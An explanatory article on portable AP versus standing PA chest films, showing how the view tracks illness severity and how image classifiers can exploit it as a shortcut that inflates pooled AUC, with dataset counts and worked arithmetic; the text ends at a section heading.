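# Portable and standing chest films as a sign of disease severity for image classifiers

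## Bedside and standing chest films, and who gets which

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a shadow picture made by passing an X-ray beam through the patient to a detector. The lungs, heart, bones and any fluid or metal in the way absorb different amounts of the beam. Frontal films come in two views. In a posteroanterior (PA) film, the beam passes through the patient from back to front, usually with the patient standing at a fixed machine. In an anteroposterior (AP) film, it passes from front to back, usually with the patient in bed or sitting.

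Patients who can walk to the X-ray department mostly get PA films, and patients too ill to stand mostly get AP films, so the view gives some indication of how ill a patient is. Researchers train image classifiers, programs that score each film for several diseases, on hospital archives that hold both kinds of film. A classifier could raise its pneumonia score because a film looks like a bedside film, without detecting any pneumonia, and this could inflate its measured accuracy.

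### How radiographers take them, and for whom

For a PA film the patient stands with the chest against the detector, rolls the shoulders forward, breathes in deeply and holds the breath. The tube is 72 inches (about 180 cm) from the detector. *Radiographic Distances* (Allen, 2022) explains that radiographers use this long distance for chests because it limits magnification of the heart. For patients lying on an X-ray table, the usual distance is 40 inches (about 100 cm).

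For a bedside film, a radiographer wheels a mobile machine to the patient, puts the detector behind the patient's back and lines up the tube by hand. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* asks for a fully upright patient where possible and a tube-to-detector distance as close to 72 inches as the room allows. For patients who are unresponsive or cannot cooperate, it accepts 40 inches or more, lying or half-sitting. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) describes 40 inches, lying or sitting, as the more frequent practice in intensive care. Mobile machines also usually lack an anti-scatter grid, a slatted screen that absorbs scattered X-rays, because it is hard to align by hand. The extra scatter degrades the image, according to *Enhanced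 visualization of mobile chest X-ray images in the intensive care setting*.

The College's general guidance on chest radiography lists an upright PA film plus a side view as routine practice. Most of its reasons for taking a portable film instead involve sick patients: those who are critically ill or unstable, are on life support, have a condition that rules out a trip to the X-ray department, or have heart or lung symptoms after major trauma or chest surgery. A few reasons are less closely tied to severity, such as checking for a collapsed lung straight after a biopsy or other procedure, or imaging a newborn. A portable film is therefore a good but not certain sign that a patient is sick.

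### The heart looks bigger on an AP film

X-rays fan out from the tube, so an object casts a larger shadow the further it is from the detector and the nearer it is to the tube. The magnification is

magnification = source-to-detector distance ÷ source-to-object distance.

The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so it is close to the detector on a PA film. On an AP film the patient faces the other way, which puts the heart further from the detector, and the tube is often closer to the patient.

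Some typical distances show the size of the effect. In *디지털방사선 환경에서 흉부 후-전 방향 검사 시 초점과 영상수용체간 거리의 적절성*, a Korean study of PA technique, 주, 임 and colleagues (2016) took the centre of a man's heart to be 8.3 cm behind the front of the chest (7.5 cm for a woman) and found a gap of 3 to 5 cm between the detector's cover and the plate inside it. With the 3 cm gap, a man's heart is 11.3 cm from the plate on a PA film. At 180 cm the magnification is 180 ÷ 168.7, or 1.07, and a heart 12 cm wide casts a shadow of 12.8 cm. Bringing the tube in to 100 cm alone raises the magnification to 100 ÷ 88.7, or 1.13, and the shadow to 13.5 cm. Turning the patient round magnifies the heart further, by an amount that depends on the depth of the chest. If it moves the heart 5 cm further from the plate (an assumed figure, for illustration), the magnification is 100 ÷ 83.7, or 1.19, and the shadow is 14.3 cm wide,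 12% wider than on the PA film at 180 cm.

Measurements on a dummy chest are close to this. In *A Study of Heart and Thoracic Size and Cardiothoracic Ratio*, Joo, Lim and colleagues (2015) measured the same model heart at 92.3 mm on a CT scan, 99.7 mm on a PA film at 180 cm and 113.3 mm on an AP film at 100 cm. The AP shadow was 14% wider than the PA one.

In living people the gap is larger. 박 (1980), in *흉부 직립위 후전상과 앙와휘 전후상에서의 심장횡경에 관한 비교*, filmed 165 healthy Korean adults standing for a PA film at 72 inches and lying down for an AP film at 40 inches. The men's hearts averaged 12.9 cm across on the standing film and 15.8 cm on the lying film, an increase of 22%. The women's averaged 12.3 cm and 14.6 cm, an increase of 19%.

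Doctors usually judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the inner width of the chest, and suspect an enlarged heart when it exceeds 0.5. On an AP film the chest shadow widens less than the heart shadow, so the ratio rises. In the same volunteers the average rose from 0.43 to 0.49 in men and from 0.44 to 0.50 in women. If the ratios followed a bell curve, the published averages and spreads imply that about 5% of these healthy adults would exceed 0.5 on the PA film, compared with around 40% of the men and nearly half of the women on the AP film. A radiologist who knows the view can allow for this, but someone who applied the usual cut-off to every film would suspect an enlarged heart in many healthy people filmed lying down.

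*The Usefulness of Magnification of the Heart Shadow in Chest Radiography* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2010) suggests that the view itself accounts for less of the change in cardiothoracic ratio than one might expect. Among 50 patients without chest disease, filmed in four set-ups, the average ratio was 0.48 standing for a PA film at 180 cm, 0.49 sitting for an AP film at the same distance, 0.50 sitting for an AP film at 100 cm, and 0.52 lying down for an AP film at 100 cm. Lying down added as much as the other two changes together. The differences are small and the figures are rounded, but an AP film of a patient who can sit up, taken from far enough away, evidently gives a ratio quite close to that of a PA film.

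### Other differences in the picture

Pereira, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models*, describe the main differences in how bones appear on AP and PA films. The shoulder blades overlap the lungs on an AP film but not on a PA film. The collarbones sit above the tops of the lungs on an AP film and cross them on a PA film. The front ribs are sharper on AP films and the back ribs on PA films. They think even people with no training in radiology might see the difference at once.

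Patients in pain or on a ventilator also often cannot take and hold a full breath. Partly filled lungs look denser at the bottom and make the heart and the centre of the chest look wider. Khan and colleagues show two films of one patient, taken minutes apart. The first, taken after a poor breath, shows clouded lung bases and a widened centre of the chest, but the film taken after a good breath looks normal.

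Lying down also moves fluid and air. In a standing patient, a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) sinks to the bottom and forms a curved upper edge that is easy to recognise. In a patient lying face up, it spreads out behind the lung and may appear only as a general haze (Yayan, 2026, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*). A pneumothorax (air that has leaked out around the lung) floats to the front of the chest instead of the top, where a reader would normally look for it. Lying down also sends more blood to the upper parts of the lung, even in healthy people. Khan and colleagues point out that radiologists regard this as normal on a lying-down film and abnormal on a PA film.

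Films from intensive care commonly show breathing tubes, feeding tubes, drains, lines in the large veins and pacemaker wires. Staff often take the film to check whether a tube is in the right place. Many films also carry printed markers. Radiographers add a letter for the patient's left or right side and, in many hospitals, words such as "AP", "PORTABLE" or "SUPINE" (lying face up). A network can detect these as easily as any other bright shape. In *Differentiation Between Anteroposterior and Posteroanterior Chest X-Ray View Position*, Hosch, Kroll and Nensa painted black patches over the digital markers before training networks to tell the two views apart, so that the networks could not use them.

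### Four things that are easy to confuse

The terms "AP", "portable", "supine" and "inpatient", which writers often use interchangeably, overlap heavily, but each can vary without the others. A mobile machine can film a patient who is sitting upright. A fixed machine can take an AP film of an outpatient in a wheelchair. An inpatient close to discharge may walk to the X-ray room for an ordinary PA film.

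| | Possible values | Main traces in the picture | In the NIH collection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | AP or PA | Heart size, shoulder blades, ribs | Yes |
| Machine | Portable or fixed | Scatter, tube distance, printed markers | No |
| Posture | Lying, half-sitting or upright | Fluid, air, depth of breath, heart width | No |
| Setting | Inpatient, outpatient or emergency | None directly, though tubes and wires hint at it | No |

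The last column refers to ChestX-ray14, a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of about 112,000 frontal films that much of the research relies on. Yayan found that its records give the view and the patient's age and sex, but not posture, type of machine, severity of illness or the reason for the film. The hospital may well have known some of this, because the American College of Radiology wants the patient's position and the tube distance recorded for every portable film. But anyone working from the public files has to use "AP" as a proxy for all four missing details.

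Even the recorded view is sometimes wrong. Hosch and colleagues had a person check the electronic labels of about 4,500 films from University Hospital Essen, and 175 of the labels, or about 4%, didn't match the person's reading.

### Confounding by indication

Diseases such as pneumonia turn up more often on AP films mainly because of which patients are filmed this way, not because of the direction of the beam. Doctors order bedside films for people who are already very ill, and very ill people have more lung disease. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, which means the reason for choosing a test or treatment is tied to the outcome under study.

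On AP films, technique and illness can both make the heart look larger, so a report of an enlarged heart may reflect a failing heart or a normal one magnified by the set-up. The two cannot be told apart from a hospital archive. Yayan argues that only paired films, AP and PA from the same patients, could separate them, and the NIH collection has no such pairs. The 1980 results from Korean volunteers are still useful because each person had both films, so the wider heart on the AP film must come from technique and posture. But healthy volunteers cannot show how much real disease there is among patients who need a bedside film.

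### The terms used for classifiers

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks trained on a large set of example films, each labeled for every disease as present or absent. In the NIH collection, the labels come from software that searched the radiologists' written reports, so they contain errors. They also depend on how the radiologist interpreted the film, which may be a poor bedside one. Prevalence is the share of films in a group that have a given label.

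The classifier gives each film a score for each disease, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a film counts as diseased. Sensitivity is the share of diseased films that the classifier then calls correctly, and specificity is the share of disease-free films that it calls correctly. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Both measures apply to any test. *Advancement in pleura effusion diagnosis*, a review that compares ultrasound with X-rays, lists an American study in which films of patients lying down had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 70% for pleural effusion. A Danish study in the same review reported 82% for both.

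The AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased film scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, anything that helps rank diseased films above disease-free ones will improve it, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

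A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Pereira and colleagues observe that shortcuts are typically easier to learn than real signs of disease. The outline of a shoulder blade over the lung, for example, is easier to spot than a faint early pneumonia. A classifier that relies on this outline may still be right most of the time, since bedside patients are sicker on average. But it misclassifies patients who don't fit that pattern, such as one who walks in with early pneumonia or one in intensive care whose lungs are clear.

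## Dataset counts of disease by view

Recognising a bedside film helps a classifier predict a disease only if the disease label is more or less common on those films in its training data. Several public collections record each film's view, so researchers can count how often each label appears with each view. The association is strong for some diseases and absent for others, and for pneumonia it has opposite directions in two of the most widely used collections.

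### The NIH collection

Yayan compared 67,299 PA films with 44,805 AP films (40% of the total) in ChestX-ray14 and reported an odds ratio for each of five findings. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a label (the number of films with it divided by the number without it) are twice as high on AP films as on PA films. After adjustment for age and sex, the ratio was 3.27 for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid, pus or cells), 1.90 for infiltration (a loose term for hazy patches in the lung), 1.66 for pleural effusion, 1.63 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and 1.19 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

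Age does not explain these differences. The average patient was 46 on the AP films and 47 on the PA films, and the ratio for infiltration stayed between 1.74 and 2.04 in every age band.

Pereira and colleagues list the share of films that are PA for each of the 14 labels in the same collection. Since 60% of all the films are PA, a label with no link to view would have a share of about 60%. The last two columns below show the prevalence of each label within each view, calculated from their counts and Yayan's totals.

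| Label | Share of its films that are PA | Prevalence on AP films | Prevalence on PA films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 12% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Consolidation | 33% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| Pneumonia | 44% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Infiltration | 47% | 23.5% | 13.9% |
| Effusion | 49% | 15.0% | 9.8% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Cardiomegaly | 56% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Emphysema | 60% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
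| Mass | 62% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Pneumothorax | 64% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Nodule (a small lump) | 66% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Pleural thickening | 71% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 84% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Hernia | 85% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| No finding | 65% | 47% | 58% |

Edema is about eleven times as common on AP films as on PA films, and pneumonia about twice as common. Six of the 14 labels are more common on PA films. One of them, hernia, is about a quarter as common on AP films, but only about 230 films in the collection have that label. Edema is labeled on just 5% of AP films, and nearly half of AP films have none of the 14 findings.

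Scarring, pleural thickening and hernias are probably more common on PA films because they are usually long-standing conditions, and people who have them can often walk to the X-ray room. Pneumothorax is a more surprising case because it can be an emergency. Radiologists may miss some cases on films of patients lying down, or patients who have recovered enough to stand may come back for repeat films. Reporting habits could also matter, since a radiologist asked whether a breathing tube is in the right place may not mention a small nodule.

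The odds ratio of 1.19 for cardiomegaly in the NIH data is surprisingly low given how much an AP film can magnify the heart. For the healthy Korean volunteers filmed in 1980, applying the usual cut-off to both films would give an odds ratio of more than 12. Yayan attributes the 1.19 to magnification, but the ratio would probably have been much higher if the radiologists had applied the cut-off without regard to view. They more likely allowed for the view when they wrote their reports, and the small remaining difference could come from magnification or from real heart disease. A network trained on these labels has to learn to make the same allowance. *PadChest* (2019), which describes another large collection of chest films, gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts cardiomegaly on AP films where the view alone makes the heart look large.

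### How far to trust the odds ratios

Yayan warns that the software-derived labels are especially unreliable for infiltration and consolidation, the two findings with the highest ratios. If radiologists also word their reports differently for bedside films, label errors will be more common in one view than in the other. The dataset has no record of severity, so the regression could adjust only for age and sex. That adjustment made almost no difference for consolidation, whose unadjusted odds ratio, calculated from the table above, is also 3.27.

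Repeated films are another problem, because Yayan's regression treats every film as independent. Pereira and colleagues count 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. A patient filmed every morning during two weeks in intensive care could add 14 AP films of the same consolidation. Yayan acknowledges that treating the films as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow, and explains that patient identifiers were not consistently available to correct for it. However, Pereira and colleagues divided the same collection so that no patient appeared in more than one part, which requires identifiers.

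As a rough correction for repeat films, suppose each patient had 3.6 films that were exact copies of one another. The intervals would then be wider by a factor of √3.6, or about 1.9, on the log scale. The 95% interval for consolidation would widen from 3.07–3.48 to about 2.9–3.7, which hardly matters. The interval for cardiomegaly would widen from 1.10–1.28 to about 1.03–1.37, and patients with unusually many films would widen it further. The link between AP films and consolidation is therefore secure, but the link with cardiomegaly may be due to chance.

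Repeated films of the same patients are less of a problem when assessing the shortcut itself. A network trains on films, so it can exploit an association between view and disease across films, even if they come from few patients.

### Pneumonia at Stanford

CheXpert is a public collection of 224,316 chest films from Stanford. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) found that among its 191,229 frontal films, 2.1% of the AP films and 3.9% of the PA films had a pneumonia label. The odds ratio for AP relative to PA films is about 0.5, compared with about 1.9 in the NIH collection. A classifier that used view as a shortcut would therefore give AP films higher pneumonia scores if trained on the NIH data and lower scores if trained on CheXpert.

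The meaning of the pneumonia label may explain part of the reversal. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and tests as well as from the film, and the symptoms don't always match what the film shows. Janizek and colleagues note that CheXpert's creators meant the label for films that "suggested primary infection as the diagnosis", and suggest that clinical information may have influenced which films received it. If a patient walks in with fever and a cough, a radiologist who finds a cloudy patch has good reason to report pneumonia. The same patch in a patient on a ventilator could be infection, fluid or collapsed lung, and a cautious radiologist may just describe an opacity. CheXpert has separate labels for lung opacity and consolidation, so the second film could be labeled as abnormal without counting as pneumonia. It also has an "uncertain" category for hedged reports, which could include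 more of the bedside films.

The mix of patients probably matters too. Pneumonia is labeled on about 2.4% of CheXpert's films overall, which implies that roughly five in six of its frontal films are AP, compared with two in five at the NIH. When most patients get an AP film, having one is a weaker sign of severe illness. The PA groups may also differ. The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital, where many standing films could be scheduled checks on study participants, while a patient who walks into a general hospital for a chest film may well have a cough. Nobody can tell from the two percentages how much each explanation contributes.

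Counts of disease by view can be unstable in small samples. CheXpert's original test set had only eight films labeled with pneumonia, and all eight were AP, the opposite of the pattern in the full collection. Janizek and colleagues moved 92 more pneumonia films into the test set before testing their classifiers.

### COVID-19 films in Britain

The National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database collects films from British hospitals for patients who had a swab test, whether positive or negative. Its disease label comes from a laboratory test, so a radiologist's reading of a bedside film cannot affect it. In *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues (2021) expected more portable films among the positives for reasons unrelated to severity, because staff could disinfect mobile machines more easily and keep them on COVID-19 wards.

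The researchers found no excess of portable films among positive patients. The image files seldom recorded whether a machine was portable, so the researchers first searched one text field for words such as "portable", which picked out 1.4% of films from positive patients and 0.9% from negative ones. These films came from eight machine models. Assuming that operators had often forgotten to note that a machine was portable, the researchers then counted every film from those models as portable. This raised the shares to 14.3% of positives (795 films) and 16.7% of negatives (927 films).

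Cushnan and colleagues think the method probably still undercounts portable films, and they recommend checking a sample of the images themselves. The comparison also depends heavily on two hospitals. One site in the Midlands supplied 1,511 of the 3,168 positive patients, and another in the East of England supplied 1,862 of the 4,332 negative patients. If the two hospitals owned different machines or filled in the text field differently, that could hide a real difference or create a false one. The negative patients were also ill enough, or suspected strongly enough of having the disease, to need both a swab and a chest film, so they may have needed portable films about as often as the positive patients did. The result is a good reason not to assume that portable films always go with the disease, but it is weak evidence that they were equally common in both groups.

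### View as a sign of severity

The counts so far concern particular diseases. There is less evidence than one might expect on whether AP films come from sicker patients in general, given that most radiologists assume they do.

Khan and colleagues note that intensive care staff rarely take PA films, so a chest film taken there is almost always AP. *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021) likewise describes AP films as strongly correlated with being in intensive care. But this doesn't mean that most AP films come from intensive care.

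The most direct evidence on death comes from Huijgens, van Baardewijk and Keijsers (2022), in *The hanging chin sign as a mortality predictor in geriatric patients*. They studied 396 patients aged 65 or over (average age 85) admitted from the emergency department to the geriatric ward of a Dutch hospital in 2018. All had a chest film on admission, and 288 (73%) had an AP film. The odds of dying in hospital were 4.33 times as high for patients with an AP film as for those with a PA film (95% interval 1.68 to 11.17). The ratio was 3.34 for death within 30 days, 2.17 within 90 days and 1.62 by the end of follow-up, which averaged 300 days.

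These ratios and the published totals imply the following numbers of deaths.

| Death | AP film (288 patients) | PA film (108 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 50 (17%) | 5 (5%) |
| Within 30 days | 67 (23%) | 9 (8%) |
| Within 90 days | 95 (33%) | 20 (19%) |
| By end of follow-up | 160 (56%) | 47 (44%) |

Almost all of the gap opens during the hospital stay and the first month, and afterwards it stays at 12 to 15 percentage points. This suggests that an AP film reflects how ill the patient was that day more than general frailty, which would likely keep widening the gap.

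View also predicted death in hospital better than age, arrival by ambulance or a risk score designed for older emergency patients, none of which had a statistically clear association with death. Huijgens and colleagues chose not to adjust for these factors because they regard the AP film as a result of illness and frailty, and adjustment would remove what the film reflects. That is the right choice here, since a classifier that picks up on the view doesn't adjust for anything either, though it would be a serious flaw in a study of treatment.

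Only five PA patients died in hospital, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also covers only one hospital, and all its patients were old and ill enough to be admitted. The difference would probably be larger if the comparison were with healthy people filmed standing at an outpatient clinic. Huijgens and colleagues did not compare length of stay by view. They compared it only between patients with and without the "hanging chin" of the title, a lower jaw that overlaps the ribs on the film, and found no clear difference.

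Networks that predict outcomes from films add little evidence about view, because they mostly show that films carry other signs of severity. *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* (Lu, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) used films from two cancer screening trials, with 10,464 and 5,493 participants. The network identified people at high long-term risk of death, even after adjustment for the radiologists' findings and standard risk factors. View is very unlikely to explain this result, since people who attend a screening appointment rarely need a bedside film.

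*Deep learning of longitudinal chest X-ray and clinical variables* (Duanmu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) set out to predict death and time on a ventilator for 186 ventilated COVID-19 patients, 76 of whom died. All of the films were portable. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* also uses portable films, and because these magnify the heart, it treats the cardiothoracic ratio as a measurement instead of a diagnosis of an enlarged heart. When every film is portable, view cannot help the prediction. Testing view as a predictor would need a hospital-wide set of portable and standing films, and a comparison of predictions made with and without view.

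### Why counts are not enough

A higher label count on AP films can have three sources: more disease among the patients, a changed appearance that radiologists mistake for disease, or a different way of writing reports. To see why the counts cannot separate them, treat the radiologist's report as a test with its own sensitivity and specificity. If *d* is the share of films from patients who really have the disease, then

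prevalence of the label = *d* × sensitivity + (1 − *d*) × (1 − specificity).

A dataset gives only the percentage of films labeled with a disease in each view. That percentage depends on how common the disease is, how often radiologists detect it, and how often they report it when it is absent. All three are unknown and can change with the view. In the NIH data, consolidation is labeled on 7.0% of AP films and 2.3% of PA films. If the reports were perfect, the disease would be three times as common among AP patients. But the percentages would be the same if 2.3% of both groups had the disease and radiologists wrongly reported it on about 5% of disease-free AP films. Errors can also make a disease look less common than it is. If radiologists missed a third of the effusions on films of patients lying down, and made no other mistakes, the true rate of effusion on AP films would be about 22%,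 compared with the labeled 15.0%.

Patients filmed in bed are generally sicker than those filmed standing, so the extreme case in which both groups have equal disease is unrealistic. But it is hard to work out how much of an odds ratio like 3.27 is due to illness.

AP and PA films of the same patient, taken within minutes of each other, would hold the disease constant. If radiologists read each film without seeing the other, any difference in their reports would come from technique and posture. Park and colleagues came close to this arrangement with 50 medical inpatients, ten in each age decade from the twenties to the sixties. But their study and the 1980 study of volunteers measured heart size in people without chest disease, so neither can show whether a radiologist is more likely to report consolidation or edema on an AP film.

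The NIH collection contains AP and PA films of the same patient, contrary to Yayan's statement. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) shows an example. Comparing the labels on a patient's AP films with those on the same patient's PA films would remove lasting differences between people, such as old scars or a chronically enlarged heart. It would not remove changes in the illness, because patients often have AP films when they are sickest and PA films once they can stand again. Pairs taken minutes apart avoid this problem but exclude anyone too ill to stand. For those patients, a same-day CT scan would be a better check, because it can show whether the disease was present without relying on the bedside film.

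## The arithmetic of pooling the two views

If disease prevalence differs between AP and PA films, for whatever reason, a classifier's AUC on the pooled films can be higher than its AUC on either view alone. Short calculations show how large this effect can be and why the classifier may lose the advantage at another hospital.

### Two routes from illness to image

Janizek and colleagues set out the problem as a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing influences the next. Two chains of arrows run from pneumonia to the film:

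pneumonia → cloudy patches in the lungs → film

pneumonia → symptoms → hospital department → machine → view → film

A classifier receives only the film, which both chains affect. Both also help predict pneumonia at the hospital that supplied the training films. But pneumonia clouds the lungs in much the same way everywhere, whereas the choice of who gets a bedside film depends on local machines and habits. Janizek and colleagues therefore identify the second chain as the one that may shift between hospitals.

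They offer the graph as one plausible but incomplete account. A broken hip also keeps a patient in bed, so conditions outside the lungs affect the view. The view can influence radiologists' reports, so another arrow should run from the view to the label.

### View as prior odds

Bayes' rule keeps the contributions of view and lungs apart. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of disease given the film = odds of disease in that view × likelihood ratio of the lung findings.

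The first factor, the prior odds, depends only on the prevalence in that view. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the findings on diseased films divided by their frequency on disease-free films of the same view.

In an invented collection, 200 of 1,000 AP films and 50 of 1,000 PA films are from patients with the disease. The prior odds of disease are therefore 1 to 4 on AP films and 1 to 19 on PA films. In both views, a certain hazy patch is four times as common with the disease as without it. For this collection, the correct probability of disease when the patch is present is 50% on an AP film (odds of 1 to 1) and 17% on a PA film (odds of 4 to 19).

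Researchers usually train networks with a loss function that rewards scores close to these probabilities. A network that can recognise the view will therefore tend to learn the prior odds along with the lung findings. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition, so every AP film's score rises by the same amount (here the logarithm of 4.75, or about 1.56) however its lungs look. At a hospital with the opposite prevalences, the correct probability for an AP film with the hazy patch would be 17%, but the network would still output 50%.

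A patient's medical history can act as a prior in the same way. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) predicted the labels of chest films from discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays, without the images. They argue that a classifier's usefulness depends partly on whether it finds direct signs of disease, because the doctor already knows the context. A doctor who orders a bedside film likewise knows that the patient is in bed, though whether a classifier should use the view is a separate question.

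### How well view predicts disease by itself

Imagine a classifier that gives every AP film a score of 1 and every PA film a score of 0. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the AUC of such a yes-or-no score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Its sensitivity is the share of diseased films that are AP, and its specificity is the share of disease-free films that are PA. Rearranged, this gives

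AUC of view alone = 0.5 + (share of diseased films that are AP − share of disease-free films that are AP) ÷ 2.

By the counts given earlier, 88% of the films labeled with edema in the NIH collection are AP, compared with 39% of the others. Predicting the edema label from view alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.39) ÷ 2, or 0.745. The figures below for other labels come from the same counts.

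| Label | AP share of films with the label | AP share of films without it | AUC of view alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 88% | 39% | 0.75 |
| Consolidation | 67% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Pneumonia | 56% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Effusion | 51% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Cardiomegaly | 44% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Hernia | 15% | 40% | 0.37 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the PA view is the better sign of disease, so a classifier that learned the link between view and hernia would reach an AUC of 0.63.

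The formula gives half credit for ties, which are common when there are only two possible scores. Muschelli found that most statistical software does the same, but one Stata command gave no credit for ties and returned 0.36 where others returned 0.60. Without credit for ties, the edema figure would fall to 0.54.

The pneumonia AUC is low considering that the label is twice as common on AP films. In CheXpert, where pneumonia is more common on PA films, treating PA as the sign of pneumonia gives an AUC of only about 0.55. View alone cannot explain a high AUC for pneumonia in either collection, though tubes or printed markers could be stronger clues. View could explain much more of a high AUC for edema. The network that Pereira and colleagues trained on the NIH films had an AUC of 0.90 for edema, but comparing this with the 0.745 from view alone doesn't show how much the network relied on view,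 because a network that ignored view could also reach 0.90 by detecting the fluid.

### Four kinds of pair

The AUC compares every diseased film with every disease-free film. With two views, there are four kinds of pair. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove that the pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs for the four kinds, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind.

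The invented collection has 250 diseased and 1,750 disease-free films, which make 437,500 pairs of one diseased and one disease-free film. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.75 within each view but scores AP films higher than PA films. As a result, it ranks a diseased AP film above a disease-free PA film 90% of the time, but a diseased PA film above a disease-free AP film only 50% of the time.

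| Diseased film | Disease-free film | Chance of correct order | Share of pairs | Share if the prevalences swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | AP | 0.75 | 36.6% | 10.9% |
| PA | PA | 0.75 | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| AP | PA | 0.90 | 43.4% | 9.1% |
| PA | AP | 0.50 | 9.1% | 43.4% |

The pooled AUC is 0.366 × 0.75 + 0.109 × 0.75 + 0.434 × 0.90 + 0.091 × 0.50, or 0.79. This is higher than the AUC on either view, although the classifier is no better at telling diseased films from disease-free ones within a view. The higher scores on AP films raise the pooled AUC when the diseased film is AP and the disease-free one is PA, and lower it in the opposite case. The first kind of pair is almost five times as common as the second.

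At a new hospital where 5% of AP films and 20% of PA films are diseased, the harmful pairs are more common. If the scores are distributed as before, the pooled AUC falls to 0.66 while the AUC within each view stays at 0.75. A classifier that ignored the view and had a 0.75 chance of ordering any pair correctly would have a pooled AUC of 0.75 at both hospitals.

The pooled AUC of a classifier that followed Bayes' rule exactly would drop more between the first hospital and the second. If the scores within each view follow bell curves, the ideal bonus for AP films at the first hospital is larger than the one assumed here. This larger bonus would raise the pooled AUC to 0.80 at the first hospital but reduce it to 0.58 at the second.

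The higher AP scores distort the pooled AUC even when the disease is equally common in both views. The four kinds of pair are then equally numerous in this example, and the pooled AUC is 0.725, slightly below the within-view figure. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, show both effects with a simulated test that gives higher readings at one of two medical centres. Pooling made the test look too accurate when 36% of people at one centre and 83% at the other had the disease, and less accurate than it was when half the people at each centre had it.

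Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give a real example, with hospitals in place of views. They trained a network on films from the NIH, where 1.2% had a pneumonia label, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. Its AUC was 0.733 on the NIH test films and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones, but 0.931 on the two together. Ranking the combined films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

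The decomposition explains how the pooled figure could be as high as 0.931. By the published counts, nearly three quarters of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia and an NIH film without it. To reach the pooled figure, the network must have ordered at least about 98% of these pairs correctly, far more than it managed within either hospital. View would normally have a much smaller effect than hospital did here, because pneumonia prevalence differed almost thirtyfold between the hospitals but only twofold between AP and PA films at the NIH.

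### One threshold for both views

A bonus for AP films also changes which patients a classifier flags when both views share a threshold. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Disease-free PA films average 0 and diseased ones 0.95, which gives an AUC of 0.75. AP films score 0.95 higher in both groups. These assumptions nearly reproduce the figures in the pair example. With the threshold at 0.95 for all films, the results are as follows.

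| Films | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC within the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 50% | 83% | 0.75 |
| AP, without the bonus | 50% | 83% | 0.75 |
| AP, with the bonus | 83% | 50% | 0.75 |

Among the 1,000 AP films, the bonus cuts missed cases from 100 to 34 but raises false alarms from 136 to 400. On PA films, the classifier still misses half of the diseased patients. The AUC within the AP films does not change, because adding the same amount to every AP score keeps them in the same order.

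*Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) describes this as movement along the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A shared threshold puts the two groups at different points on the same curve. One example in the paper is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. PSA rises with age, so a single threshold produces many more false alarms in older men. Men with prostate cancer also tend to be older, which makes the test look more accurate in a mixed-age group than among men of the same age.

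Chest films show a similar gap in sensitivity. With one threshold per disease, the network of Pereira and colleagues detected 90% of edema cases on AP films and 52% on PA films. A bonus for AP films would produce this gap, but they did not report specificity for each view. If specificity was much lower on AP films, a bonus is a likely explanation. If it was similar, the edema was probably easier to see in the bedside patients, who may have had more severe edema.

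Differences in the patient mix can also change both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found that both measures differed between racial groups and between the sexes. Resampling the test films to even out characteristics such as age and disease prevalence reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

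### Which measurements can expose a shortcut

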